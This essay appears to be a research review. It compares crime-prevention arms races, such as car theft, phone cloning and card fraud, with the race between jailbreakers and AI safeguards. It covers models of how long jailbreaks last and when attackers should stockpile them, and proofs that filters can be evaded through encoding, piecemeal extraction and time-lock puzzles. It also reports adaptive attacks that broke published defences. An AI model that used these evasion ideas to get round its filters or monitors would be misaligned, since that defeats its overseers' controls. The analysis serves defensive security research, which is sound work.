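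Researchers disagree about how long steering locks remained effective. Webb concludes that their effect was sustained in all three countries. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office report, say that the locks worked for a limited period. They cite 1992 interviews in which 20% of car thieves in Greater Manchester claimed they could get into a car and drive it away within 30 seconds. Thieves may exaggerate, but British vehicle crime was surging at the time, so the locks were clearly not enough by themselves.

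### Engine immobilisers and keyless cars

The next device was the electronic immobiliser, which blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is present. It prevents hot-wiring, then the usual way of starting a stolen car. The European Union adopted a rule in 1995 requiring immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998, partly because thefts had surged after the fall of the Iron Curtain opened new markets for stolen cars.

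van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records on 24 car models to measure the effect. Different models got the device as standard in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the economists could separate its effect from the age of the car and from the general trend in theft. Cars with an immobiliser had a theft risk about 75% lower. Older cars without one had a risk about 25% higher than before, because some thieves had switched to them.

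The economists subtract one figure from the other and conclude that the immobiliser cut car theft by about 50% overall. This estimate is rough because it assumes one unprotected car for every protected one, when the ratio kept changing as owners scrapped old cars. The estimate of switching was also imprecise. The conclusion that the benefit outweighed the displacement is more reliable than the exact figure. The economists put the cost at about €1,500 per prevented theft. Motorcycle theft in the Netherlands fell over the same period, so thieves don't seem to have switched to motorcycles.

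Morgan and colleagues found that immobilisers took between eight and 14 years to reach half the cars on the road in seven nations. England and Wales, Scotland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia reached that point in about 2000, and the United States and Canada in about 2006. In the five years before it, the change in thefts ranged from a 33% fall to a 9% rise. In the five years after it, thefts fell by between 34% and 46% in all seven. Thefts fell by similar amounts after nations reached the same threshold at different dates, which is good evidence that immobilisers caused much of the fall.

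Immobilisers can't explain the whole decline in vehicle theft. Theft in England and Wales started falling in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had an immobiliser, and burglary fell around the same time. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle theft. In Australia, vehicle thefts kept rising until 2001, more than a decade after the first immobilisers appeared, probably because thieves still had so many unprotected cars to choose from.

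Thieves took about ten years to find a practical way to disable the immobiliser. Until then they needed the key, and some burgled or robbed the owner to get it, which is a worse crime than the car theft the device prevented. Eventually they learned to reprogram a car's electronics so that it would start without the original key. This method required preparation and technical knowledge, and at first it had little visible effect on theft rates.

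In January 2016, Morgan and colleagues offered four possible reasons why so few thieves were using equipment that was already on sale. There might be fewer would-be thieves, the price and planning might put off opportunists, other security such as cameras might still deter theft, or thieves might not yet have heard about the equipment. They found the last possibility the most worrying.

Theft did then rise, but the main weakness was in a new product, the keyless car. These cars unlock and start when the owner's key is nearby, and thieves learned to intercept or manipulate the radio signal between key and car. *Alarming Rise In Vehicle Thefts Using Signal Manipulation* reports an analysis of official data by the firm RTA Law, which found that offenders used such methods in 13% of vehicle thefts in 2018–19 and 58% in 2023–24. The immobiliser in these cars may still work as designed, but it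 does not stop a thief if the car registers the key as present.

Glantz, Williams and Greig found in *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK*, a study for the defence and security think tank RUSI, that vehicle theft had risen by 75% in a decade after falling for 20 years. They describe manufacturers as caught in an expensive arms race, but also blame under-resourced police and the export trade in stolen cars. Vehicle theft is still well below its peak. Morgan and colleagues put vehicle crime in 2013–14 at about a fifth of its mid-1990s level, so even a 75% rise from there would leave most of the earlier fall in place.

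Carmakers and Parliament have both responded to car theft. Insurance Journal's *UK Car Theft Crisis Pits Manufacturers Against High-Tech Gangs* (2025) reports that carmakers have introduced trackers and keyless systems that "go to sleep" when not in use. NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft* explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, hold or supply keyless-theft devices without a legitimate purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison.

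The rise may have stopped. Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year* cites survey estimates of about 96,000 thefts in England and Wales in the year to June 2025, down 4,000 on the year before but far above the 58,000 of 2016–17. The Office for National Statistics counted 312,231 vehicle offences in police records in the year to June 2026, a fall of 7%, though that total also includes thefts from vehicles.

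Walford (2026), in *Vehicle Theft Declines But–Still Be Careful*, uses federal and industry data to report that vehicle theft in the United States fell in 2025 to its lowest level in decades. Americans drive keyless cars too, so the technical weakness of those cars can't alone determine how many cars thieves steal.

### Cloned mobile phones

American mobile phones of the early 1990s broadcast the numbers that identified them to the network. Criminals picked up these numbers with scanners and programmed them into other phones, so the original customer was billed for the criminals' calls. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, estimate that this "cloning" and a related trick using constantly changing numbers were costing the industry about $800 million a year by 1995.

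Phone cloning spread as Ekblom would expect, through tools that replaced skill. RCR Wireless' *Both bandits and crimefighters are sophisticated in fraud fight* describes menu-driven cloning software that was easy to copy and reports that the average street price of a cloned phone fell from $1,500 to $500 or less.

Carriers responded with several measures at once. Radio fingerprinting recognised the slight differences between individual transmitters, so a network could cut off a call when the phone's signal did not match its number. Carriers also used PINs, software that flagged unusual calling patterns, and authentication, in which a phone proved its identity using a secret it never broadcast. According to RCR Wireless, the industry association credited an "arsenal of containment tools" for the fall in fraud.

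Some fraudsters switched to phones that loaded a new stolen number after every call, which defeated the software that looked for unusual patterns. The other measures still worked against them, and by the end of the 1990s the industry had virtually eliminated phone cloning. This is the clearest case here of a method that died out within a few years of its peak.

It is less clear whether the fraudsters stopped. Clarke and colleagues found little sign that they moved to other kinds of mobile phone fraud. But the director of fraud solutions at AT&T Wireless called subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account under a false identity, "much, much worse than cloning" (RCR Wireless, *Fraud more difficult to detect as industry advances*). *Fraud finds new face in identification theft* (Gregson, 2001) likewise describes fraudsters shifting from the networks towards customers' identities, which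 were easier targets.

Dollar losses help reconcile the two views. The industry later put its losses from subscription fraud at more than $150 million a year. Even if former cloners caused all of it, that would be less than a fifth of the losses from cloning and the related fraud. Gregson calls such estimates educated guesses at best, and they leave out the harm to people who had to repair their credit records, which is presumably what the AT&T director had in mind.

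The carriers also had a reason to stop short of eliminating fraud. A specialist at the credit bureau Equifax doubted that losses would fall much below 1%, because managers would put less energy and money into the problem once losses reached that level. Ekblom describes this kind of settlement.

### Payment cards

Card fraud has gone through more rounds. British losses fell in the mid-1990s after two fairly simple measures: shops had to seek authorisation for smaller purchases than before, and banks found safer ways to post new cards. When losses climbed again, part of the increase came from counterfeit cards, reportedly made by organised gangs.

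The next measure was chip and PIN, which British banks and shops rolled out between 2003 and 2006. The chip performs a calculation that a copy of the card's magnetic stripe cannot reproduce, and the PIN makes a stolen card harder to use in a shop. According to APACS, the British payments association, annual losses on lost and stolen cards roughly halved between 2004 and 2008, from about £114 million to £54 million.

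Increases in other kinds of fraud more than offset the drop. Losses from purchases made without the card, mostly online or by phone, rose from about £151 million to £328 million. Counterfeiting fell and then rose above its old level, because criminals could copy the magnetic stripe still on British cards and use the copies in countries without chip readers. Total losses rose from about £505 million in 2004 to a record £610 million in 2008.

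Some of that increase came from the rapid growth of online shopping rather than from displacement. By 2011, total losses had fallen to about £341 million, as more countries adopted chip cards and as banks and retailers improved their checks on online purchases.

Fraud against bank and card accounts is growing again. The Office for National Statistics estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 2.8 million incidents of bank and credit account fraud in the year to June 2026, 13% more than a year earlier. The category includes fraud involving cheques, online accounts and false applications for credit as well as cards, and the estimate counts incidents rather than money lost. Still, the increase shows that two decades of chip and PIN have not ended the wider contest between fraudsters and banks.

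### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month, often to people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. The main countermeasure is police action against the sellers. Researchers can measure its effect week by week because sensors around the internet record many of the attacks.

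In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used five years of such records to test the effects of several interventions. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader interventions reduced attacks for longer. When Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closed its marketplace for booters in 2016, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI made arrests and seized several booters' websites, and attacks fell by about a third for at least 10 weeks.

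Police forces in several countries then seized sites on a larger scale, in waves in December 2022 and May 2023. Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and that all of those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The returning sites had 80–90% fewer visitors, which suggests that customers don't automatically follow a seller to a new address.

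The first wave of police action cut the number of attacks by only 20–40%, for about six weeks at most, and the second had a minimal effect. A booter is cheap to rebuild, its customers can find another one, and the weaknesses the attacks exploit remain in computers that neither the police nor the victims control. But some operators left the market, and users came to see it as less safe. Repeated police action may therefore keep the trade smaller, even though no single operation has a lasting effect.

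### How often crime moves elsewhere

These histories include a lot of displacement, but systematic reviews suggest that it is usually limited. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many of them looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review had 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of these, and the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare sizes, less crime tended to move to other places than was prevented.

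*Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network, explains why many offenders stop instead of moving elsewhere. Much crime depends on an opportunity, such as an unguarded item in a busy shop, and someone who would take it may not go looking for another. Burglars know their own neighbourhoods, and working in a new one takes time and brings new risks. Organised groups are more likely to move because they have more money, contacts and experience, and more to lose by stopping. The briefing gives the example of human traffickers, who may shift to another region or country.

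The reviews probably understate displacement in an arms race because researchers usually look for it in the surrounding streets, so they would miss a card fraudster who moves from shops to websites. In Britain, total car thefts kept rising for at least three years after steering locks arrived, partly because thieves switched to older cars. Morgan and colleagues think displacement can cancel the gains from security for years when enough unprotected targets remain.

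A criminal method can disappear while the type of offence continues and the offenders stay active. Phone cloning died out, but mobile phone fraud continued at what seems to have been a lower level. The cloners may have retired, opened accounts in false names or moved into some other business, and a count of cloned phones would be the same in each case. Judging a security measure by the disappearance of one method therefore tends to overrate it, though assuming that every offender has moved on would underrate it.

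### Why some races settled and others reopened

The phone carriers had the advantage of controlling the whole system. Every call had to pass through their networks, so they could add a check that protected customers without anyone buying a new phone. British carmakers controlled only the cars they had yet to sell. Police who seize booters control even less, since the sellers can rent another server the same day. A company that runs a hosted AI model is closer to the carriers' position.

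Controlling a system does not prevent fraud if parts of it are left unprotected. Banks and card networks ran their own system and could refuse any payment, but chip and PIN protected only purchases in shops that used it. Criminals did not need to defeat the chip because they could still use card numbers online and copied magnetic stripes abroad.

How quickly a safeguard spreads matters for similar reasons. West Germany had steering locks on all cars within a year, and its car theft rate kept falling for well over a decade. Britain used much the same device but let it spread as people bought new cars, so thieves could keep stealing older ones for years. Clarke and the criminologist Patricia Harris suggested that the sudden German change also broke up a culture of car theft among teenagers. That is plausible, but German statistics did not separate cars from motorcycles before 1963, so nobody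 knows how sharply car theft fell at first.

New technology restarted the races that had seemed under control, and it usually arrived for reasons unrelated to crime. Carmakers introduced keyless entry because drivers liked it, and shops went online to follow their customers. Existing defences kept working against the attacks they were designed for, but offenders used the new openings. In Germany, a different kind of change came after 1989, when open borders made stolen cars easier to sell. For safes, the only comparable change has been the cash machine.

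Easier alternatives can help to settle a race by drawing offenders away from the original target. Thieves may have moved from German cars to unprotected mopeds, and phone fraudsters from cloning phones to opening false accounts. This is a success for whoever defends the original target, but society gains only if the alternative does less harm or attracts fewer people. Stealing car keys from people's homes does at least as much harm as the thefts that immobilisers prevented, although it was rare enough that immobilisers were still worth having.

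Complete and rapid coverage looks like the most important of these conditions, because it is the clearest difference between German and British steering locks, which were similar devices from a similar period. Five histories are too few to settle the question. The carriers had control, speed and several different defences at once, so we can't tell which of the three ended cloning, and cloning might have returned if the analogue network had lasted another 20 years.

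The five races are not a fair sample either. People remember safes and payment cards because those contests were long and inventive, and few would write the history of a lock that thieves ignored or a fraud that one dull rule ended. Prevention researchers also favour successes. The collection that reprinted Webb's study is subtitled *Successful Case Studies*, and its editor introduced the study as proof that a sceptical reviewer had been wrong. Remembering the long contests makes races look longer than they usually are, and favouring successes makes security measures look more durable.

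## Mathematical models of jailbreak lifetimes and limits on filtering

The histories of cars and payment cards show that a race between offenders and security can last for decades. How much offenders gain depends on how long each method works and how long they take to find the next one. A simple calculation illustrates why both matter. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from a published study.

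Suppose a jailbreak works for L days on average before the developer patches it, and an attacker then needs D days on average to find another. Over many rounds, the attacker has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

L / (L + D)

If L is 5 days and D is 1 day, the attacker has a working jailbreak 83% of the time. If D rises to 30 days, that share falls to 14%. Offenders can therefore have little usable access even if they always find another jailbreak eventually.

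The share depends only on the ratio of D to L, so a developer gains as much by patching twice as fast as by making the search take twice as long. If L and D stay constant, the cycle of jailbreaks and patches continues at a stable level of harm, which depends partly on the share.

The calculation describes one attacker who starts searching only after a patch. Ten attackers working separately and sharing their results would do much better. With L at 5 days and D at 30, at least one of them would have a working jailbreak 79% of the time, if their jailbreaks failed at unrelated times. But sharing also tends to shorten L, since forum users complain of methods that last a week or less. An attacker can also start looking for the next jailbreak while the current one still works. With the same figures, this shortens the gap only from 30 days to about 25, but it would almost close the gap if searches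 were much shorter than jailbreak lifetimes.

### When an attacker should wait

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker uses each jailbreak immediately. The 2026 blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* considers an attacker who might save one for a more capable AI model. Waiting makes the jailbreak more valuable if it still works, but gives the developer more time to fix the weakness.

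In the post's formula, h is the half-life of the jailbreak in months, τ is the number of months in which AI capabilities double, and Δ is the delay. The chance that the jailbreak still works after the delay is 2^(−Δ/h). Its value grows by one unit with each doubling, so a jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is the chance of survival multiplied by the value:

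U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The attacker should keep waiting as long as the value grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks. The value grows at a proportional rate of 1/(τ + Δ) a month, while the chance of survival shrinks at a rate of ln 2/h, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Setting the two rates equal gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative

A jailbreak with half-life h lasts h/ln 2 on average, and waiting benefits the attacker only if this average lifetime is longer than the doubling time τ. The post takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on work by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, so the half-life must be more than about 3 months for waiting to help. With a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is about 13 months. With a half-life of a week, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak at once.

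Waiting is also risky. After 13 months, a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life has a 47% chance of still working. If it does, it is worth four times as much as before, so waiting has 1.9 times the expected value of immediate use. A group with dozens of jailbreaks can accept that risk, but someone with only one who needs money this month probably can't.

Any reason to prefer money now has the same effect as a shorter half-life. If this attacker also values income half as much for every six months it is delayed, the effective half-life is 4 months and the best delay drops to about six weeks. An attacker as impulsive as the impulsive burglars Wright and Decker interviewed in St Louis would hardly wait.

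### How far the assumptions matter

The post notes that value may grow faster or slower than the straight line it assumes. If value doubled whenever capabilities doubled, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would always gain by waiting longer, while one with a shorter half-life would do best to act immediately. If value instead stopped growing at twice today's level, no attacker would gain by waiting more than 4.3 months.

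Value also grows only if a jailbroken model keeps its abilities. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports this assumption with tests of 840 combinations of model, benchmark and jailbreak, using the best result from ten ways of prompting for each combination. More capable models could also follow complicated prompts that weaker ones could not. However, a criminal's income may not rise in proportion to benchmark scores.

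The assumption of a fixed half-life is harder to defend. It implies that an old jailbreak is no more likely to fail next month than a new one, just as Van Valen claimed that old species are no more likely to go extinct than new ones. But developers replace hosted models in steps, and each replacement may disable many jailbreaks at once. Fable 5.1, for example, came out about three months after Fable 5. If every such release disabled half of all secret jailbreaks, their half-life would be about three months, almost exactly the point at which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

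Work on automated attacks gives another reason to doubt that jailbreaks stay effective. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found that AI attackers succeed much less often once their target is more capable than they are. A stored jailbreak may likewise work less often as its targets improve, since it stays the same. The comparison is loose, because an AI attacker can try something new.

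The formula also uses a single half-life, but it needs one for a jailbreak that its owner keeps secret and another for a jailbreak already in use. Using a jailbreak makes it easier to discover, as the post notes. If it didn't, the attacker could profit from the jailbreak today and again next year, and would have no reason to wait.

We can extend the post's model by assuming that an attacker, having started, keeps using the jailbreak until the developer patches it, which takes m months on average. The best delay is then h/ln 2 − τ − m. For a secret half-life of 12 months, the best delay stays close to 13 months if the developer patches the jailbreak within a week of first use, but falls to about 7 months if the patch takes 6 months. The case for saving a jailbreak is therefore strongest when the developer would catch it quickly. We also can't infer from the short lifetimes reported on forums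 whether skilled attackers should wait, because those lifetimes are for jailbreaks that many people were already using.

### Secret software flaws and stockpiles

The closest evidence on secret methods comes from zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied a rare collection of them for RAND, an American research organisation. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes the collection as 207 exploits, or working attacks, that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016.

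The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before they became public. A quarter became public within 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). The median was about five years. With a constant half-life of five years, a quarter would become public within about 2.1 years and another quarter would last more than 10. A constant half-life is therefore a fair approximation for software flaws, although somewhat more of them became public early than it implies. The average is an estimate because 40% of the flaws were still secret when the study ended (Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017)).

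Outsiders rarely found the same flaws. RAND's news release *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) gives a rate of about 5.7% a year. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, Ablon cautions that the rate depends on the time interval examined, so figures for different intervals are not directly comparable.

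If a jailbreak has a half-life of five years, the post's formula implies that an attacker should save it for almost seven. That seems implausible for a hosted model. A software flaw can remain in old code for a decade, but an AI developer retrains the whole model, changes its filters and can search recent traffic for attacks. An attacker also gains nothing by waiting with a downloaded open-weight model, because that copy never improves.

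Even software exploits are expensive to stockpile, because updates keep breaking them. RAND estimated in a separate report that a programme to keep at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost between $125 million and $375 million over five years, which a government could afford but few criminals could. That is $5 million to $15 million a year for each weapon if the programme keeps exactly five. Minor updates arrived every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, so stockpiled exploits stop working much sooner for some targets than for others.

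The post concludes that people may be overestimating today's safeguards, because the public sees only the attacks that someone is willing to reveal. It says some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks already. It adds that other groups could create strong ones but won't bother until AI models are more useful to them. Governments face a similar choice about whether to disclose software flaws. Lawfare notes that if flaws last long enough and outsiders rediscover them rarely enough, even an official review acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose them.

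This is a sound argument about what patient attackers would do, but weak evidence that they are doing it. Powerful attacks would be absent whether skilled groups were hoarding jailbreaks or had none. Hoarding would be more plausible if a burst of unusually strong jailbreaks appeared soon after the release of a much more capable model, and if they also worked on models from a year or two before. Even that pattern would not be conclusive, because attackers might simply have tried harder once they had more to gain.

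Developers can discourage attackers from hoarding jailbreaks by paying testers to find the same weaknesses. If testing cut the half-life of secret jailbreaks from 12 months to 3, an attacker would gain almost nothing by waiting. The attacker would probably use the jailbreak now, on a weaker model, and the developer could then catch it.

### Why no filter can be perfect

Two theoretical papers prove that, under certain assumptions, no filter can stop every jailbreak without blocking any legitimate requests. A filter that did this would let a developer end the race.

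*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge the meaning of a text rather than look for particular words. It begins with requests and answers that contain programs. Rice's theorem establishes that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way, so no filter can sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard on real computers too.

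Their next result covers texts of limited length and assumes that the AI model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, that the user can decode it, and that the filter has access only to the answer, not to the code. They count an encoded forbidden text as forbidden because the user can recover the original. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in code, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or block everything.

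This result doesn't apply to many real filters, including Fable 5's, because they check the request as well as the answer. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a request may contain arbitrary instructions, and judging those raises the problem with programs again.

Glukhov and colleagues also show that a user can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. In the extreme case, a filter that allows only two different answers still lets a user recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 5,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 40,000 requests, which a monitoring system has a good chance of noticing. Less extreme versions need fewer requests, but the user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. They accept that this requirement often limits the attack, and they recommend access controls and user monitoring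 alongside filters.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography instead. Its main theorem assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the AI model, can't inspect the model's internal workings, and must let ordinary requests through. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but others can solve only through a long series of steps, which extra computers can't speed up.

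The standard puzzle relies on a number made by multiplying two large primes. The solver must repeatedly square another number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by that product. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can use them to skip to the answer. A harmful request hidden behind such a puzzle looks ordinary to a fast filter, while a more powerful AI model has time to solve it.

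Ball and colleagues prove that there is at least one AI model for which every fast filter fails. They designed that model for the proof and admit that its behaviour is contrived. To defend using a contrived example, they cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which the thieves exploited a weakness that had once seemed artificial. The theft is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show that commercial models resemble the one in the proof. Two further theorems cover much more powerful filters, but only if the AI model cooperates with the attacker using a secret or public key.

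They have a similar theorem for filters on answers, which holds even if the filter is more powerful than the AI model. In this setting, neither the filter nor the model can directly check whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They say a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

Whether the main theorem applies to a product depends on facts its developer could publish, such as how much computing power the filter gets and whether it can read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with external filters alone. The theorem supports this if safety means a guarantee, but it doesn't rule out external filters that stop most attacks.

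These results also don't make jailbreaks easy. At most, they imply that D in the opening calculation is finite, which could mean an hour or ten years. Safecracking is now very rare, even though every safe can be opened. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that the team has broken every model it tried, though one took over seven hours.

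### Models in which the race settles

The impossibility results concern fixed filters, or at least filters as a class, whereas developers keep repairing theirs. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated repair can eventually stop every attack in a finite set. The result requires that testers always have some chance of finding each remaining attack, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them.

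If the list has N attacks and testers have at least a probability ε of finding each remaining one in every round, the chance that any attack is left after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With a million attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 1,840 rounds are enough to bring that chance below 1%. With a thousand attacks, about 1,150 are enough. The number of rounds needed depends much less on the length of the list than on how easily testers can find its most obscure attack.

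The benefit of broad patches is much larger. Suppose testers pick one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round. If each patch stops only the attack picked, they need about 7,500 rounds on average to stop all 1,000. If the attacks belong to ten equal families and each patch stops a whole family, they need about 29 rounds. This supports the critics who call narrow fixes "bandaids", although real families of jailbreaks don't have such clear boundaries.

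The list of attacks also grows as AI models accept longer conversations and use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the list keeps growing, developers can eventually stop each attack and still always be exposed to another, so the arms race may never end even if every repair is permanent.

Their second model deals with money. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The defender chooses how fast to discover weaknesses and how fast to repair them after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. The attacker gives up if

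discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × r / c

where v is what the attacker gains for each unit of time that the attack works, r is how productive the search is, and c is what each unit of effort costs. Below this threshold, the chance that the attacker gets in first is one minus the square root of the fraction of the threshold that the defender has reached. A defender a quarter of the way there faces a 50% chance of a break-in and could deter the attacker completely by doubling both rates.

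As AI models become more useful to criminals, v rises and so does the threshold. If v doubled, the defender would have to increase both rates by about 41% to stay in the same position relative to the threshold.

The defender may also choose to stop short of the threshold. More spending on discovery is worthwhile only while it prevents more loss than it costs, so the two sides can reach an equilibrium in which some attacks still succeed, much as the American phone carriers seem to have accepted a low level of fraud. But the game is simpler than real jailbreaking, because the attacker decides once how much effort to put into a single weakness and never learns from earlier rounds.

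*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models how attackers and defenders adjust over time. It covers cybersecurity in general, but the problem is close to that of AI safeguards. In the model, the odds of a break-in equal the odds before either side invested in AI, multiplied by the strength of the attack and divided by the strength of the defence. If the odds start at 1 to 4, and the attacker becomes twice as strong while the defender becomes four times as strong, they fall to 1 to 8. The attacker's investment also makes the defender's investment less useful, an effect Bono calls the adversarial discount.

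Under certain conditions, the race settles at the same point wherever it starts. If the discount is small, attacks using AI stop being profitable and the defender does well. If it is large, both sides keep spending heavily even after the race stops escalating, an outcome Bono calls a "costly steady state".

The proof of convergence depends mainly on the condition that the attacker's investment doesn't wear down the defence too quickly. If it does, the race may have several resting points, and Bono excludes such cases. Nobody yet knows how quickly attackers wear down defences against jailbreaks, so the proof assumes much of what one would want to find out. The resting point also moves whenever a new technology changes the strength of attacks, as Ekblom would expect.

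Bono's main practical conclusion is that a defender with many systems to protect does much better if an attack on one helps to detect attacks on the others. The developer of a hosted model is well placed for this because it can see attacks on all its users. Information shared between rival developers helps all of them, so each has too little reason to pay for it.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the same kind of game to a single conversation. At equilibrium, the defender chooses every reply with the attacker's best next move in mind. A polite redirection may look safe but be worse than a refusal, because it may give the attacker another turn. This model may help developers design replies, but it has little bearing on whether jailbreaks become rarer over the years.

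### The data these models need

Most of the quantities in these formulas have no reliable public estimates. To calculate L and D, a researcher would need to know when each jailbreak started and stopped working and when the same users found a replacement, but a developer's records contain only some of this information.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend on queries before finding a universal jailbreak for a given AI model and subject, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The attacker tries candidate jailbreaks one at a time, so the cost falls if more of them work. The method also distinguishes a model with ten separate weaknesses from one with a single weakness that appears in ten versions. But the candidates are combinations of techniques from a fixed set, so the estimate is closer to the cost of searching that set than of inventing a new technique.

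The half-life of secret jailbreaks is harder to measure. Testers could keep a collection of them private and retest it every month, but they would be leaving weaknesses open to study them. A safer method is to test each newly reported jailbreak on older versions of the same model. That would show how long the weakness had existed before anyone reported it, though not whether an attacker had known about it. The timing formula also requires an estimate of how criminals' income grows with the model's capability, which benchmark scores can't provide.

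To apply Majumdar and Chavan's model, a developer could measure its discovery and repair rates and rerun old jailbreaks after every update to check that the patches still work. Attackers' costs and profits are much harder to observe. Bono's model requires measuring the attack success rate against the same safeguard at several levels of attacker spending, which researchers can do in an experiment.

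## Experiments that pit attackers against safeguards

In an experiment, researchers can keep a safeguard unchanged, choose who attacks it and count how often the attackers succeed. The success rate depends heavily on how hard the attackers try. Many published defences looked almost perfect because their inventors had tested them on lists of old attacks, which didn't show how well the defences would resist new ones.

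### Twelve defences retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against harder, adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Every attack followed the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. In some runs an AI model learned by trial and error which inputs worked, and in others a program generated new candidates from old ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online contest.

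| Kind of defence | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

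Some defenses had performed much better against ready-made attacks. On one benchmark, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of these attacks, and MetaSecAlign had a reported rate of 2%. But each attempt in the table is a whole search, which can include many failed tries, so a rate of 96% does not mean that an ordinary user would succeed 96 times in 100.

An automated attacker succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when it had full knowledge of it. This rough comparison suggests that keeping the design secret helped a little, which fits Ekblom's warning about safeguards that depend on attackers' ignorance.

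On a selected set of tasks and defences, the human contestants as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favours the humans, because a task counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it.

These results are less relevant to jailbreaks than the headline figure suggests. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly jailbreak defences. The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack someone else's AI. The attackers also had help that a criminal might lack, such as a filter's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues gave them plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break.

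### Anthropic's classifiers under attack

Anthropic has tried to measure that difficulty for the filters it calls classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find a universal jailbreak that would make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the task (the best estimate is 4,720), and none of them got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

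One report that at first looked like a success turned out to depend on a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for a moment after the filter had triggered. The filter had worked, but a real attacker would still have got the text.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be a usable product, so the company built a more lenient version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same title as the paper, reports a test on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The retests by Nasr and colleagues are a reason for some caution about this result, because the generated attacks could not learn from their failures.

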